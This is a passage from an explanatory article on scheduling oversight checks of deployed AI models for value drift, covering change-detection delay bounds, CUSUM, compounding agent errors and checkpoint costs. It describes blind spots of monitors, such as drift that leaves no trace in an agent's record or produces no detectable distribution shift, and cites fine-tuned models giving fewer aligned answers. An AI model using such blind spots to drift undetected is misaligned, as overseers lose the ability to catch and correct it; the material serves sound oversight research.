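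The operator can avoid the problem by limiting the longest gap. In the example without self-monitoring, taking an exact reading every ten steps also covers 10% of steps, but the standard deviation just before each reading is only 0.52. Perfectly regular timing has a drawback in systems that oscillate. In the earlier particle example, no sensor could determine the velocity from readings taken half an oscillation apart. Park and Sahai showed in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that slightly irregular timing removes this difficulty, and that the arrival threshold then depends only on the fastest-growing direction. A sensible schedule would therefore vary the timing a little and set a firm maximum on the gap.

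### A sudden change

If one outside check is enough to identify drift, the delay after a sudden change is the wait for the next check. With a check every 50 steps, that is about 25 steps on average. But even a well-behaved model sometimes gives a bad answer, so the operator often has to accumulate evidence over several checks.

*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gives a lower bound on the delay in detecting a change. The bound depends on g, the average number of observations between false alarms, which the operator chooses, and D, the KL divergence of the distribution after the change from the one before it. When g is large, the worst-case average delay is at least about ln(g)/D. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each observation after the change provides D units of evidence on average, and an alarm that is rarely false needs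 ln(g) units. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a later proof by Lai that the same limit applies without assuming the worst possible data before the change.

With g at 10,000 and D at 0.02, the delay is about 460 observations. D is 0.02 when a score with a bell-shaped distribution shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation. Halving that shift cuts D to a quarter and raises the delay to about 1,840. Reducing false alarms lengthens the delay much less. With D still at 0.02, raising g to a million increases the delay only from 460 to about 690.

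The CUSUM method comes close to this limit. For each observation, it calculates the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is after the change than before, and adds this to a running total. The total is kept from going below zero, because otherwise a long period without change could push it far down and delay detection of a later change. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total reaches about ln(g). The calculation requires a description of the data both before and after the change, and a monitor designed without knowing what kind of drift to expect will usually take longer.

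If D is zero, the operator will never detect the change, however long they wait. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that D is zero only when the observations have exactly the same distribution before and after the change. A push that moves v and r equally leaves the distribution of the gap readings unchanged, so only outside readings can provide evidence of it.

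Results from Kaplan allow an estimate of D for one kind of drift in a real model. The table uses the share of aligned answers that Qwen3.5-9B gave to questions about self-interest after training on correct or harmful medical advice. Each answer counts as an independent observation, and g is 10,000.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning before the answer | Aligned answers, correct advice → harmful | D | Delay by Lorden's formula |
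|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 84.4% → 63.5% | 0.13 | about 70 answers |
| 75% | 256 tokens | 93.9% → 89.2% | 0.016 | about 580 |
| 100% | None | 84.4% → 44.6% | 0.42 | about 22 |
| 100% | 256 tokens | 93.9% → 73.5% | 0.21 | about 44 |

For the model trained on 75% harmful advice, a few sentences of reasoning make detection take eight times as long. The delays count only answers that someone has judged, so if people judge one answer in 20, a delay of 580 judged answers means 11,600 answers in all. Timing also matters for monitors that use frozen human labels, and *Who Drifted* warns that the checks on a judge have to gather evidence faster than the alarm they protect.

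Some changes are much easier to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* studied the point where a language model starts to make things up, using 33 measurements per token. It estimated D at about 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of only 1.3 tokens when false alarms come every 100 tokens on average. The estimate assumes the 33 measurements vary independently, so it could be too high. It also required labelled examples of text before and after the model went wrong, which nobody has for a kind of value drift that hasn't yet appeared.

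### Errors that compound over a long task

Li and colleagues approach the frequency of checks differently. They divide a task into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries. Suppose each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier ones were. The chance that L units in a row are all correct is then at least p^L. If the operator wants this chance to reach some target before each checkpoint, the longest permitted stretch is:

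L* = the whole part of ln(target) / ln(p)

With p at 0.95 and a target probability of 0.5, L* is 13 units, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Raising p to 0.99 increases L* to 68 units. Keeping p at 0.95 but raising the target to 0.9 reduces L* to 2 units.

The rule describes how errors compound and doesn't account for whether checkpoints catch them. L* would still be 13 if the checkpoints never corrected anything. Li and colleagues represent the quality of the checks separately with q, the chance that a checkpoint corrects a faulty result. For a task of 100 units with p at 0.95 and q at 0.99, checking every 13 units means eight checkpoints, and the chance that at least one of them leaves an error is at most 3.83%. With a single check at the end, that chance is at most 0.99%.

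The two figures don't show that one final check is safer, because they measure different events. The 3.83% includes errors that a later checkpoint corrects. Both figures are also upper limits, so the true rates could be in the opposite order, and Li and colleagues say the bounds can't rank the schedules. The assumption that q is the same in both cases is also doubtful, because correcting 100 units of work at the end is probably harder than correcting 13. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, may be impossible to correct by then, which is why Li and colleagues also require a check before any serious irreversible action.

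Operators can roughly estimate p from tests of how long a task an AI agent can complete. Li and colleagues cite figures from the evaluation group METR for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 55 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. If a unit is five minutes of such work, the first figure implies a p of about 0.94 and the second about 0.95, which suggests that a constant p is a reasonable approximation for this model. But METR counts a run as a success even if the agent made errors and recovered from them, so these figures don't measure quite the same thing as p. They also measure competence, and an agent could become better at long tasks while pursuing the wrong goal in all of them.

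After a first error, p may no longer apply. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason before acting, while a Qwen3 model that did reason stayed fairly steady over 100 turns. This doesn't change L*, which covers only stretches with no error so far, but it means more errors can build up before a late check.

### Balancing the cost of checks

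The rules so far start from a tolerance or a target. An operator can instead choose the interval between checks that minimises total work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent that goes back to its last checkpoint whenever a check fails. The best interval is roughly √(c/p) steps, where c is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and p is the fraction of steps that go wrong. If a check takes as much work as one step and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is about ten steps.

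Engineers already use a similar rule to decide how often to save progress while training large models, in case the hardware crashes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 graphics chips that failed every 56.2 hours on average, when a save took about 18 to 32 seconds. The best interval between saves was about an hour, which would have lost 1.72% of the run's time to saves and failures. The team used 81.5 minutes in one phase and lost 1.82%, so the interval doesn't have to be exactly right. But the rule works because engineers can easily notice and count crashes. Value drift doesn't stop the machine, so an operator can learn how often it happens only from the same outside checks that the rule is meant to schedule.

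Checks don't have to be evenly spaced. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) works backwards from the final check of a multi-step task to find where earlier checks would save the user the most time. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every three, five or seven steps with checks triggered by signs of trouble. The triggered checks cost substantially less on both benchmarks and gave more accurate results on one. For value drift, triggered checks can supplement regular ones but not replace them, because drift that leaves no trace in the agent's record will never trigger a check.

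### What an operator could measure

The operator chooses the tolerance, the target and the acceptable rate of false alarms. The other quantities must be measured, and some are much easier to measure than others.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | Time and money spent on past checks | Little |
| p, the reliability of each unit | Success rates on similar tasks | Whether success on tasks reflects the right goal |
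| q, the reliability of a checkpoint | Plant known errors and count the corrections | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| D, the evidence per observation | Compare judged answers before and after a known change | D for a change that nobody foresaw, which may be zero |
| Size of the random pushes | Repeat outside readings and measure their spread | What scale to use, since values have no agreed unit |
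| Growth factor a | Compare how fast small and large displacements grow | Whether growth stays the same as drift increases |
| Correlation between pushes to v and r | Take outside readings of both | Whether the next cause of drift will affect both |

Li and colleagues stress that p and q have to be validated separately in each deployment. The quantities in the last three rows are even harder to determine, because they describe the drift itself, and nobody has measured them for the values of a deployed language model. The frequencies calculated from the two-number model therefore show how the answer depends on the kind of drift, but they aren't recommendations for any real system.

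An operator could start with frequent checks and check less often if no drift appears. If 300 independent, accurate checks find no drift, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of intervals contain drift that such checks would detect. This holds only while conditions stay the same, so the count has to start again after an update to the model, its instructions or its work.
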